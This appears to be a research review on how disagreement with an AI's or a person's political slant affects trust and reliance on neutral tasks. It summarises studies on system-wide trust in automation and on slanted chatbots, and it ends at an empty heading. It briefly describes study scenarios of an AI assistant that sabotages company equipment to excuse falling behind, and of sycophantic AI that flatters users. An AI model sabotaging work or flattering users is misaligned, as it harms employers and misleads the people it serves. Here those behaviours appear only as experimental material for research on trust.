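*Disagreement Spillovers* (Bonomi, 2024) examines sources that give advice and an opinion that readers may dislike in the same message, much as a chatbot might in a long conversation. The experiments involved roughly 6,500 American adults. In the main one, people first gave their views on abortion. Some then read a short argument for or against joining the CPTPP, a trade agreement among about a dozen mostly Pacific countries. Others read the same argument with a passage before or after it that took a firm position on abortion, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether the United States should join.

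The argument for joining the trade agreement was much less persuasive when paired with a view on abortion that the reader rejected. Support for the agreement was 13 percentage points lower than among people who read the trade argument alone. It was also 11 points lower than in the control group, so the combination reduced support. The argument against joining was also less persuasive when paired with a view the reader rejected, and support was 20 points higher than it would have been without that view. Both pro-life and pro-choice readers reacted this way, and after the argument for joining, the drop was about 12 points among pro-life readers and 14 or 15 among pro-choice readers.

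A view on abortion that the reader shared changed support by only about 2 points after one argument and less than 1 point after the other, and neither change was statistically significant.

Bonomi ran several checks on why this happened. The effect survived among independents and when the message described the speaker as non-partisan, so readers were not just using abortion to guess the speaker's party. The pro-life passage on its own left views of the trade agreement unchanged, so thinking about abortion did not turn people against it. The most telling check attributed the two passages to unrelated speakers, and it showed that the effect depended on readers disagreeing with the person who gave the trade argument. Among pro-choice readers, the pro-life passage cut the argument's persuasive effect by 11 points when one speaker gave both passages, but did not reduce it when the speakers were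 different.

A second experiment paired a proposal for lower income taxes and a higher sales tax with a call to ban adoption by transgender people. Opponents of the ban became 8 points less likely to support the tax change. Bonomi found little sign of an effect in the opposite direction, from an economic opinion to views on abortion or adoption.

According to Bonomi, a moral disagreement makes people more conscious of their own group, and they then back away from a position they have started to associate with the other group. The lack of any gain from agreement is one reason to prefer this account to a simple version of rational trust, in which a loss from disagreement should come with a gain from agreement.

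Trade policy is itself political. Someone who disagrees with a reader about abortion may also want different things from the economy, so some of this caution could be sensible. More than 85% of the control group also chose one of the two middle options on the trade agreement, "somewhat support" or "somewhat oppose", which suggests that their opinions were easy to shift. The passages were also much blunter than a chatbot's slant usually is. One called the life of the unborn "a gift of God".

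The asymmetry carries over best to AI. If people trust a source less when they oppose its slant but no more when they share it, a study that pools users from both sides will find a net loss of trust, and a company can't expect loyalty from one half of its customers to make up for suspicion from the other half.

### Scientists who post about politics

People often know a scientist's politics from social media but can't check the scientist's work, and many chatbot users are in roughly the same position. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, estimate that 44% of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter took a side on at least one of five political issues between 2016 and 2022. They then tested how such posts affect a scientist's reputation.

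In the main experiment, 1,704 Americans each rated the credibility of five invented scientists from 0 to 10. The scientists' gender, field, seniority and university varied at random. Each profile included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that marked the scientist as a strong or moderate Democrat, a strong or moderate Republican, or neutral. On average, people rated the strong Republican 39% less credible than the neutral scientist, the strong Democrat 11% less, the moderate Republican 9% less and the moderate Democrat 7% less. A second sample of 2,000 people gave nearly the same results.

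The ratings differed by party. Democratic respondents rated the strong Republican 60% below the neutral scientist and the moderate Republican 18% below. Republicans rated the strong Democrat 26% below the neutral scientist and the moderate Democrat 16% below. Respondents again gave scientists little credit for sharing their politics. Democrats rated scientists on their own side about the same as neutral ones. Republicans rated the moderate Republican 3% higher than the neutral scientist but the strong Republican 12% lower.

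Each scientist's field varied at random, so a tweet on a medical subject might come from a professor of medicine or a professor of literature. Alabrese and colleagues found that the match between a scientist's field and the subject of the tweet made no difference to credibility. It should have mattered if people were judging whether a scientist's politics could distort that scientist's own research, so they seem to have lowered their opinion of the whole person. This was a side analysis, though, and "credible" can mean honest as well as skilled, so the ratings may not reflect any judgment about ability. Respondents also expected to receive an opinion piece by a real scientist like the one they rated highest, which gave them a reason to rate political opponents lower regardless of skill.

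In another test, respondents saw an economist's post about new research on how certain policies harm migrants' health, a finding that suits the left. The research stayed the same, but the economist's biography contained either no political signal, the phrase "advocate for equality" or the phrase "proud patriot". Among Democrats, the patriotic biography lowered the economist's credibility by 8.6%, while the egalitarian one raised it by only 1.7%. Among Republicans, the egalitarian biography lowered credibility by about 5% and the patriotic one raised it by about 5%. So the lopsided pattern in Bonomi is common but not universal.

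### Nature's endorsement of Biden

In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang of Stanford (not the Zhang who worked with Rand) measured what people did as well as what they thought. *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, had endorsed Biden in 2020. In summer 2021, as the Delta variant of COVID-19 spread, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans. Half read a short summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

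Among Trump supporters, the endorsement reduced not only belief that *Nature* was unbiased, by 0.63 standard deviations, but also belief that it was well informed, by 0.85. Both effects are large. The greater drop in perceived knowledge is odd, since backing a candidate seems more relevant to a journal's neutrality. One possible reason is that Trump supporters already doubted that *Nature* was unbiased, so they had less trust in its neutrality to lose. Biden supporters' belief that *Nature* was well informed rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, and their belief that it was unbiased did not change significantly.

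Participants could then request an easy-to-read article about how well vaccines worked against new variants, from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic (an American hospital group), news websites, any combination of these, or none. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had read about the redesign requested the *Nature* article, and the figure was 14.2 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Reading about the endorsement therefore led some Trump supporters to turn down health information from a top scientific journal when public interest in the subject was at its height.

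Before the experiment, Zhang asked people how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This fits the idea that people were learning something new about the journal, rather than just reacting to a reminder of politics. A user who already assumes a chatbot leans left should likewise be less affected by one more slanted answer than a user who had thought it neutral.

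This is still not a neutral task. *Nature* had attacked Trump's handling of the pandemic, and vaccines were a partisan subject by 2021, so a Trump supporter who avoided the journal's vaccine article was being cautious about a closely related topic. The survey did not find the same loss of trust on climate change. The endorsement had no significant effect on whether participants believed a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The survey took place in one sitting, so nobody knows how long the distrust lasted.

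Zhang also found that Trump supporters lost some trust in American scientists in general, rating them 0.13 standard deviations lower on being informed and 0.16 lower on being unbiased. This finding looks less secure than the others. In *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reran the analysis on the same data and added further tests. They confirmed the strong damage to trust in *Nature* itself but found weaker evidence of damage to trust in scientists as a whole. If the same holds for AI, a user offended by one chatbot may switch to a rival rather than give up on chatbots. The reanalysis used no new participants, so it checks the calculations but doesn't show whether the effect would appear again in a fresh sample.

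### Replacing the stranger with a machine

In all these experiments, participants thought the sources were people or a journal edited by people, although the blap experiments actually used computer programs. How much of the pattern would remain if people knew they were dealing with a machine depends on which explanation is right.

Bonomi's explanation requires the speaker to belong to a rival group. Some users may find it hard to see a chatbot as an opponent, since it doesn't vote or go to church, but others may group it with the company that made it. Zhang and Rand found a stereotype about a group of voters, which has no obvious equivalent for software. Plenty of Democrats think Trump voters are bad at judging the news, but few conservatives can have a settled view that left-leaning programs are bad at arithmetic. The halo effect requires only a bad impression, which people can form of a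 machine as easily as of a stranger.

Chatbots also give their regular users much more evidence of skill than the four strangers did. New users, and those who ask for things they can't check, are more like the participants who sorted blaps.

Chatbots usually give weaker political signals than the sources in the blap experiments, where an opposed source disagreed with the participant on about 16 of 20 political statements in a single session. Someone who asks a chatbot about politics once a month, and gets a hedged answer each time, would take years to see that much disagreement. Because the experiments used such a strong signal, selected participants who had noticed it, and set a task that nobody could learn, the 9 to 13 point gap in rated skill that Marks and colleagues found is more likely to be near the top of the range for chatbots than in the middle.

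The range of questions a chatbot answers could push the other way. The disagreement over abortion stopped mattering when a different person gave the advice about trade, and most human advisers are separate in this way, since people don't usually ask their accountant about abortion. A general-purpose chatbot answers both kinds of question under the same name and in the same tone, so a user can't credit the spreadsheet formula to a different speaker.

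## Do users carry distrust from one function of a machine to another?

A chatbot that discusses rent control and then writes an invoice formula is one machine with several functions. Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have long worried that someone who loses trust in one function of such a machine may stop using others that work perfectly. In their experiments the function makes errors, for example by raising a false alarm, rather than showing political bias. But the experiments show how far people generalise from one part of a machine to the rest, and some also record whether people use the rest less.

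### One bad gauge among several

An operator with component-specific trust judges each part of a system by its own record. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has high functional specificity. An operator with system-wide trust applies one opinion of the whole system to every part. Suppose one warning device is always right and another is right 75% of the time. An operator with system-wide trust may treat both as right about 88% of the time, and so trust the first too little and the second too much.

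Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people trust each automated aid separately or trust the system as a whole. They asked 36 people to do a tracking task that simulated flying a drone while watching two gauges for faults. Each gauge had its own automated aid, whose advice participants could follow or ignore. The aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, according to Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* Keller and Rice concluded that people had combined their experience of both aids into a single impression of the system's reliability, so an unreliable aid made them trust a perfect one less.

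The unreliable aid was half of that system, which may have made it hard to ignore, so later experiments added more gauges. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011) used four gauges in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, with aids that were right either 70% or 100% of the time. Information and feedback about the aids improved people's overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid suggested that they still mostly treated the aids as one system.

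Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013), in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects*, tested people with up to eight gauges. With eight, seven aids never made a mistake, and the eighth was either perfect or right 70% of the time. When the eighth was faulty, people lost trust in the perfect aids too. If they had averaged the aids' reliability, they would have lost little trust, since the eight together were still right about 96% of the time. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, report that this distrust affected behavior. People were less ready to act when a perfect aid raised an alarm, and less ready to assume that all was well when it stayed silent.

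False alarms spread more distrust to other functions than missed faults did. This may be because a false alarm immediately wastes the operator's effort, while she may never notice a missed fault. If chatbot users react similarly, an unwanted political lecture should reduce trust in the chatbot's other abilities more than a summary that leaves out one side's best argument, even if the summary misleads more people.

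### When people keep the parts separate

In the experiments that Lee and See cite, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in the others. The setting was different, with participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant in which one subsystem sometimes failed and the other two always worked (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022, *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*).

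Lopez and colleagues offer two reasons why the plant operators judged each part separately when the gauge watchers did not. Many of the experiments that found system-wide trust put people under time pressure or gave them a second task, which leaves little attention for tracking each part. Most of them also tested beginners for less than an hour. Only three studies in this literature ran over several days, and all three are among the few that found component-specific trust. This suggests that people may learn with practice which parts of a machine to trust. If so, a daily chatbot user should generalise less from one bad answer than a first-time user.

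Helping people distinguish between a system's components has had mixed results. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which four drones differed in colour, wing shape and size, but people still trusted them as a group. In another experiment, people who received feedback on each component's performance no longer trusted all the components equally, but the unreliable one still reduced their trust in the others.

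Lopez and colleagues had 82 students use a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms of a house. The students could move sliders themselves or hand the job to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had a different assistant, with its own name and voice, for each room. Everything worked perfectly for 12 rounds. Over the next 48, the automation for the living room failed 40% of the time, and the assistant announced each failure.

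| | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in living-room automation (0–100) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms' automation (0–100) | 46 | 65 | 45 | 42 |
| Rounds using living-room automation | 35% | 28% | 35% | 22% |
| Rounds using the other rooms' automation | 34% | 51% | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, the students lost trust only in the living-room assistant. With one voice, they also came to trust the other three rooms more. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust, because the students changed their minds about parts that had not changed. But the gauge experiments found the opposite. The living-room failures may have made the other rooms look good by comparison. The students may also have been learning that the other rooms' automation was reliable, since they had at first rated their trust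 in a perfect system at only about 46 out of 100. But that would not explain why students with four voices did not learn the same thing.

Across both groups, use of the automation fell in the living room and rose elsewhere. In the raw averages, all of the rise came from students with one voice, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

The result shows that a fault in one function of a machine with a single voice does not have to reduce trust in the rest, and a chatbot also has a single voice. However, little was at stake, because most students were sure they could set the lights themselves and a wrong setting had no consequences for them. The assistant also told them which room had gone wrong, whereas a chatbot that gives a slanted answer does not point out the slant or say which other subjects it might affect.

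### Distrust without evidence

In the gauge and lighting experiments, people could see how the other parts performed. Rice and colleagues tested what people assume when they cannot. They asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. For some, the oxygen masks dropped by mistake, and the pilot explained that the automation behind them had failed but that there was no emergency. Participants then rated their trust in the automation for the masks, the autopilot, the wing flaps, the landing gear and the seat-back screens. Those who had read about the masks trusted the other devices less too, though the story did not mention them. Winter, Rice and Reid had earlier found the same pattern when they gave the same story to European participants, in *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*.

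In a second version, 120 Americans imagined driving a rental car whose low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. Their trust in the cruise control, backup camera, power steering and antilock brakes fell.

This can be reasonable. A faulty fuel light in a rental car is some evidence that the company neglects its cars and may have neglected the brakes too. The passengers could have reasoned the same way about the airline. The participants were responding to a possible common cause, as chatbot users may be.

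Emotion seems to have played a part, however. Rice and colleagues asked participants about a dozen characteristics, including age, income and familiarity with automation. Only one, how negatively they felt when automated devices fail, predicted how much trust they lost in the devices that had not failed. It accounted for 21% of the variation in the flight story and 18% in the car story. With only about 50 or 60 people in each analysis, the study could easily have missed weaker predictors. Participants were also rating an imaginary situation, and real passengers may have to rely on a device even if they distrust it.

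### From grammar to travel plans

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the experiment closest to everyday chatbot use. In it, 240 American adults did three tasks with the same AI assistant: finding grammar errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time, from 0 to 100.

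Biswas and colleagues scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The tasks came in random order, so someone who had just watched the AI fail at grammar could go on to a task it did well.

Biswas and colleagues found that if one participant's belief in the AI was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, her belief at the start of the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. They conclude that people form one general impression of an AI and carry it from task to task.

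However, the true carryover was probably smaller than 3 to 4 points. Some people are more optimistic about AI than others, and they would give higher numbers before and after every task even if they learned nothing. When Biswas and colleagues compared each participant's beliefs only with that person's own beliefs at other times, the carryover fell to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. That estimate is probably too low, because it rests on two observations per person. Anyone who happened to start the second task with an unusually high belief would tend to finish that task with a high belief too, then return to a more typical one on the third.

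The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task is a better guide, since it depended on the random order and not on anyone's optimism. Each extra 10 points of accuracy raised the starting belief on the next task by about 0.9 points. At that rate, people would start the next task with a belief only about 5 points higher after seeing the AI get 90% of the picture questions right than after seeing it get 30% of the grammar questions right. So some distrust carried over from one neutral task to another, but not much, considering how badly the AI had done.

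The effect on behavior would have been even smaller. Participants who thought the AI more accurate were more likely to let it answer, and those who were confident in their own ability were less likely to. By the published estimates, lowering the starting belief in the AI's accuracy by 3.5 points would reduce the share of people who let it answer a question from 50% to about 48%. On these figures, the bookkeeper who has just seen her chatbot botch a travel plan would use its formulas almost as often as before.

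Biswas and colleagues assume that a rational user would judge the system completely afresh on each task, which is debatable when the same system does all three. Their tasks also look very different from one another. Carryover might be larger between tasks that look more alike, such as summarising a political debate and summarising a contract.

People also seem to pay little attention to what an error implies about an AI's general ability. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people used an AI to generate diagrams, and it made mistakes 10%, 30% or 50% of the time on either easy or hard ones. People used it less when it made more mistakes. Failing at something easy is usually a worse sign, but mistakes on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than mistakes on hard ones.

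### How long a bad impression lasts

Biswas and colleagues also measured how quickly people change their minds within a task. They compared people with Bayes' rule, which gives how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. That amount depends on how firmly the person already held the belief. To measure this, they asked each participant what she would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what she would believe if it were wrong. A person whose two answers hardly differ holds her belief firmly, as if she had already seen the AI answer many questions.

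After each answer, the belief should then change by

(result − current belief) ÷ (n + t)

Here the result is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, n is the number of earlier answers that the person's starting belief is worth, and t is the number of answers she has now seen. Suppose she starts out thinking that the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. If the AI's first answer is wrong, her belief should fall by 80 ÷ 11, or about 7 points. The participants' beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which here would be a little under 4 points. This fraction stayed between 47% and 52% when Biswas and colleagues changed how they handled participants whose answers to the imaginary questions made no sense.

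Because people change their minds slowly, one bad answer lowers their trust less than Bayes' rule implies, but the lost trust also takes longer to recover. Suppose something lowers the bookkeeper's expectations of the chatbot's formulas by 6 points, and she again holds her belief as firmly as if she had seen ten answers. If she followed Bayes' rule, ten correct formulas would shrink the drop to 3 points. If she changed her expectations only half as much as the rule requires after each formula, the drop would still be just over 4 points after ten correct formulas, and she would need about 30 to bring it down to 3. At one formula a week, that would take more than half a year.

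Even this calculation assumes that she keeps asking and can tell that the formulas work. Participants saw the AI's answer in every round, including when they had answered for themselves. A real user who stops asking won't see the correct answers that could change her mind, a problem Lee and See describe. If she has concluded that the chatbot is dishonest, Reeder and Brewer's theory implies that its correct answers will do even less to restore her trust than the calculation assumes.

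### From one AI to another

Distrust of one algorithm can also spread to others. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, used a survey experiment to study whether people who see one algorithm perform badly become averse to unrelated ones. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people did become less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues attribute this to lower human-AI collective efficacy, which is roughly a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together.

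In four experiments set in different contexts, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that errors by an AI lowered people's opinions of other AI systems more than comparable errors by a human lowered their opinions of other humans. In *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*, they suggest that this is because people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. People assume that a clerk's error was a lapse or that the clerk will do better next time, but they tend to see an AI's error as part of how such systems work, which would apply to other AIs too.

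Longoni and colleagues found a similar pattern in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, who read stories about mistakes in running government welfare programmes. An AI's failure affected opinions of other AIs more than a human official's failure affected opinions of other officials.

Greater anger at machines doesn't explain this. Qin, Zhou and Zhong compared reactions to human and AI errors among 250 people in *Why human mistakes hurt more?* and found that human errors provoked stronger negative emotions, whether the errors were serious or minor. A person can be only mildly annoyed by a chatbot and still decide that chatbots are unreliable, or be furious with one clerk and still trust clerks in general.

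These findings complicate the idea that a user who dislikes one chatbot's politics will simply switch to a rival, since she will distrust the rival too if her distrust covers AI in general. They also make spillover harder to measure. An experiment that compares how the same people treat a slanted model and a neutral one would miss any distrust that had spread to both, so it also needs a group that never sees the slanted model.

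### When the fault is moral

People may see a slanted answer as a moral failing instead of an error, and the studies with gauges and travel plans cannot show how people react to moral failings. Researchers on robots separate performance trust, which corresponds to ability trust, from moral trust, which corresponds to integrity trust. A moral failing may also do more damage than an error, so a larger loss of trust could reflect the damage alone. *Evaluation of Performance-Trust vs Moral-Trust Violation in 3D Environment* (2022) controls for this by giving a robot two failures, one moral and one of performance, that do equal damage to the individual's score and the team's score. Any difference in trust should then come from the kind of failure.

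*A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which people worked with a robot that repeatedly broke their trust and then tried to repair it with a message. Offering compensation restored trust most effectively. Moral failings did more harm than other failings to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. This suggests that people may avoid a machine they consider unprincipled. But the study measured people's stated willingness to work with the robot in general. They did not have to choose whether to accept its help on something unrelated to its misconduct.

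Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, studied how far moral disapproval spreads. They had 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either an AI chatbot or a human, who does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. In one version, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software on the company's equipment as an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted colleagues' work and got many employees into trouble. In the other, the assistant installed ordinary software and did its job.

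Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to behave badly in various ways, such as breaking the law. The sabotage raised the average rating from 2.63 to 4.53 for the chatbot and from 2.67 to 5.30 for the human. It also raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 and of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. This effect on other assistants seems slightly larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant.

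In a second study of 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and participants were asked about AIs in general and humans in general. The AI's sabotage still made them think worse of all AIs, but the human's did not make them think worse of all humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as similar to one another, as they often see members of groups they don't belong to. Participants also had a lifetime of experience with humans to weigh against one bad employee, and much less experience with AIs.

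Neither study measured trust in the assistant's abilities or whether people would use it. Manoli and colleagues asked whether it was likely to act morally or immorally and whether it deserved moral concern. Their results show that moral opinions spread, but not whether someone who now expects chatbots to break the law would also expect them to make arithmetic mistakes. Stellar and Willer found that people thought less of an immoral man's skill at his job, but their participants were not judging a machine.

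The sabotage would also have been a poor test of whether distrust spreads to neutral tasks, even if Manoli and colleagues had asked about the assistant's calculations. An assistant that damages its employer's computers to avoid work is a risk on every task, so it would be sensible to refuse its help with arithmetic.

None of these experiments on errors or moral failings varied an AI's political slant. Slant differs from these failures because participants could agree on what had gone wrong. Everyone sees a light that stays off as a failure, and nearly everyone disapproves of sabotage. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the screen showed the correct answer after every round, so each participant received the same evidence about the AI. Nobody can show the bookkeeper the correct answer on rent control, so she has to judge the chatbot by her own opinion.

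## Does an AI's political slant change reliance on it for neutral tasks?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people talk politics with a slanted or an even-handed chatbot and then choose whether to use its help on a neutral task. The closest experiments vary an AI's politics, or what people believe about its politics, and then measure related outcomes such as general trust in chatbots, ratings of the AI's competence, or willingness to give it more responsibility.

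### A warning that ChatGPT favours the other party

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, by Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison, reports the most useful experiment for judging the size of the effect. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed one such belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view without inventing evidence.

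Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and another quarter read a general notice that AI systems can't be perfectly neutral. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For half of that group, the warning also described political donations and remarks by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and showed him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

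Agreement with the mistaken belief, measured from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points among people who saw no message and by 0.86 points among those who saw the stronger warning. The warning therefore cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). About 34% of people who saw no message gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. The general notice that AI can be biased made no detectable difference, so people reacted specifically to the news that ChatGPT favoured their opponents.

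The 28% reflects people discounting political answers, not spillover to neutral tasks. All six beliefs concerned economic policy, where a source that favours the other party might well mislead, and ChatGPT was openly arguing with the participants. A bookkeeper who resists a slanted chatbot's case against rent control is discounting a political answer, much as Birnbaum and Stegner's students discounted a car valuation from the seller's friend. The transcripts fit this reading, since strongly warned people wrote and argued more but were not noticeably more dismissive. A user who asks for an invoice formula has no comparable argument to dispute.

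A survey question after the conversation comes closer to measuring spillover. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked how much people trusted chatbots like ChatGPT to give them "reliable information on topics you care about". The stronger warning lowered this general trust by 0.10 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.17), a little less than half the 0.22 standard deviation loss of persuasion. A drop of 0.10 is hard to see in individuals. A randomly chosen warned person would report lower trust than a randomly chosen unwarned person about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

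Even this figure could overstate the effect on neutral tasks. Someone who has just argued about tax policy may well think of politics when asked about "topics you care about". Participants also rated ChatGPT's political bias shortly before the trust question, which would have reminded them of the warning. But the question was about chatbots in general, so someone who had lost trust only in ChatGPT might have answered as before. And a warning that takes a minute to read may reduce trust less than months of answers that a user finds unfair.

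The other survey answers suggest that the effect weakens with distance from politics. The stronger warning reduced support for politicians using AI to learn about policy by 0.24 standard deviations. It caused smaller drops in willingness to debate politics and economics with ChatGPT again (0.20) and in general trust. If that trend continued, trust in a spreadsheet formula would fall by less than 0.10. The trend is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap.

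DiGiuseppe and Robison also inadvertently came close to running a neutral test. About 7% of the 2,414 people they first surveyed held none of the six mistaken beliefs, and these people talked with ChatGPT about the value of iPhones compared with Android phones. If the warnings made them less persuadable about phones, that would be good evidence of spillover. But this group had only about 170 people, roughly 40 for each version of the message, and the main analysis left them out.

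### Ratings of competence after a disagreement

Most users learn about a chatbot's slant from its answers, not from a warning. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) studied that situation with 1,000 British adults in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. Each person spent three to five minutes discussing a contested subject, such as higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research, with an assistant instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the assistant.

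People rated an assistant higher when it shared their opinion. For each standard deviation by which a person's opinion was closer to the assistant's side, their rating of its competence was 0.19 standard deviations higher and their trust in it was 0.22 standard deviations higher. These effects are modest, and people rated the assistants well overall, with an average of 3.86 out of 5 for competence.

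Someone who rates an assistant's competence right after arguing with it about taxes is probably rating how well it argued about taxes, so the competence result may not be a halo effect, though it looks like one. An assistant that overlooks what she considers the best argument may really seem less skilled to her. Eder and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the assistant's skill at another task or use it for one. They also did not include an assistant that took no side, so it is unclear from the ratings whether people rewarded agreement or punished disagreement.

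The ratings also predicted influence poorly. Participants rated the assistants that agreed with them as more persuasive, but changed their own opinions more after talking with assistants that disagreed. This may be partly because people who disagree with an assistant have more room to shift toward its position.

An AI that agrees with its users can seem more capable to them even when the dispute isn't political. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, AI systems' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on their conduct. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The AI either took the user's side or said the user was in the wrong.

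Cheng and colleagues measured performance trust (whether the AI was dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) separately from moral trust (qualities such as truthfulness, integrity and goodwill). The AI that took the user's side scored 6% higher on both kinds of trust in the imagined dispute. In the live conversation, it scored 8% higher on performance trust and 9% higher on moral trust. Ratings of ability rose almost as much as ratings of character, even though siding with someone in a family quarrel has little bearing on how meticulous an AI is.

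That is the strongest sign in these experiments that users' feelings about an AI's verdict affect how they judge its ability. However, the less agreeable chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so part of the gap may be users' reaction to being condemned. Participants also rated how likely they were to use the AI again for "similar questions". Ratings were 13% higher for the flattering one, but the question didn't cover unrelated tasks such as spreadsheets.

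A small 2025 experiment helps to show whether people reward chatbots that share their politics or penalize those that don't, because it included moderate replies. In it, 66 liberal and conservative Americans rated screenshots of chatbots answering questions on subjects such as gun laws, immigration and abortion. On a seven-point scale, they gave replies that confirmed their views 0.55 points more performance trust than replies that challenged them, and 0.97 points more moral trust. Moderate replies did about as well as confirming ones, scoring 0.56 and 0.85 points above the challenging replies. People therefore seem to have penalized opposed chatbots without rewarding like-minded ones, as Bonomi's readers did with views on abortion.

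### Giving a like-minded AI more responsibility

Messer (2025), in *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, reports three experiments, with 513 people in total, on responses to politically slanted text and images. People who thought the AI's slant matched their own politics accepted the AI more readily and relied on it more. They were more willing to give it access to sensitive functions on their phones and to endorse its use in approving loans and moderating social media. Messer attributes this to people treating the AI as a social actor and taking its agreement with them as a sign of objectivity.

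Access to a phone is the most neutral of these outcomes because it isn't a political question. But it depends mainly on whether the user thinks the AI will handle private information responsibly, so a change would reflect trust in the AI's integrity rather than in abilities such as arithmetic. Loan approval and content moderation are less neutral. An AI doing either can favour one group over another, so users have good reason to care about its politics.

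The effect was also associated with how much people thought the AI agreed with them. People who already like AI may be quicker to see their own views in its output, and would probably grant it more access whatever its politics. Comparing people who saw agreement with people who didn't could therefore exaggerate the slant's effect.

In the first experiment in *Artificial Ideologies*, a paper for a 2026 sociology conference, 483 people used an AI that either shared their views on politics, race or gender, or presented itself as neutral. They judged the like-minded AI to be more objective, which statistically accounted for their greater willingness to let it make decisions. Conservatives responded more strongly to a like-minded AI on politics and race.

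This result conflicts with the small experiment on screenshots, where moderate replies did as well as agreeable ones. Users may have disliked the neutral AI. Someone with strong views on race or gender could see deliberate neutrality as evasion, or even as a slant against her. If so, researchers who use a neutral assistant as the baseline could mistake dislike of it for a benefit of agreement.

In the sociologist's second experiment, 636 people talked with a like-minded or neutral AI, which then sent them a message arguing against their position on a local zoning measure. Liberals who received the AI's recommendation became significantly less likely to vote for the measure, and conservatives did not change. A vote on zoning is closer to a neutral task than a conversation about ideology is, but zoning also divides people politically.

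People can also see a political slant in an AI that only detects patterns. In *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore (2025) described a reliable pattern-detection system to 804 people in three studies. In one story, it found that a loan manager had rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples, and in another, that a judge had ruled against companies in unusually many pollution cases. Participants' trust in the system and support for investigating the person it flagged depended partly on whether the finding suited their politics, even after Liu and Moore controlled for general attitudes to AI.

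Counting rejected applications is arithmetic, but the participants were reacting to what the count implied about a loan manager or a judge, so they were still doubting a political claim. The stories show how easily a neutral task can become political. If the bookkeeper's chatbot adds up her invoices and the total supports a landlord's complaint about rent control, a user who favors rent control might question the sum.

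Some of these effects may not last. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, people trusted AI less after an own-party chatbot disagreed with them. The researchers surveyed most of the 1,983 participants again at least a month later, and by then almost all of the effects on their feelings about the two parties had faded. They didn't ask about trust in AI again, so the study can't show whether it recovered.

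### Following a slanted AI's advice

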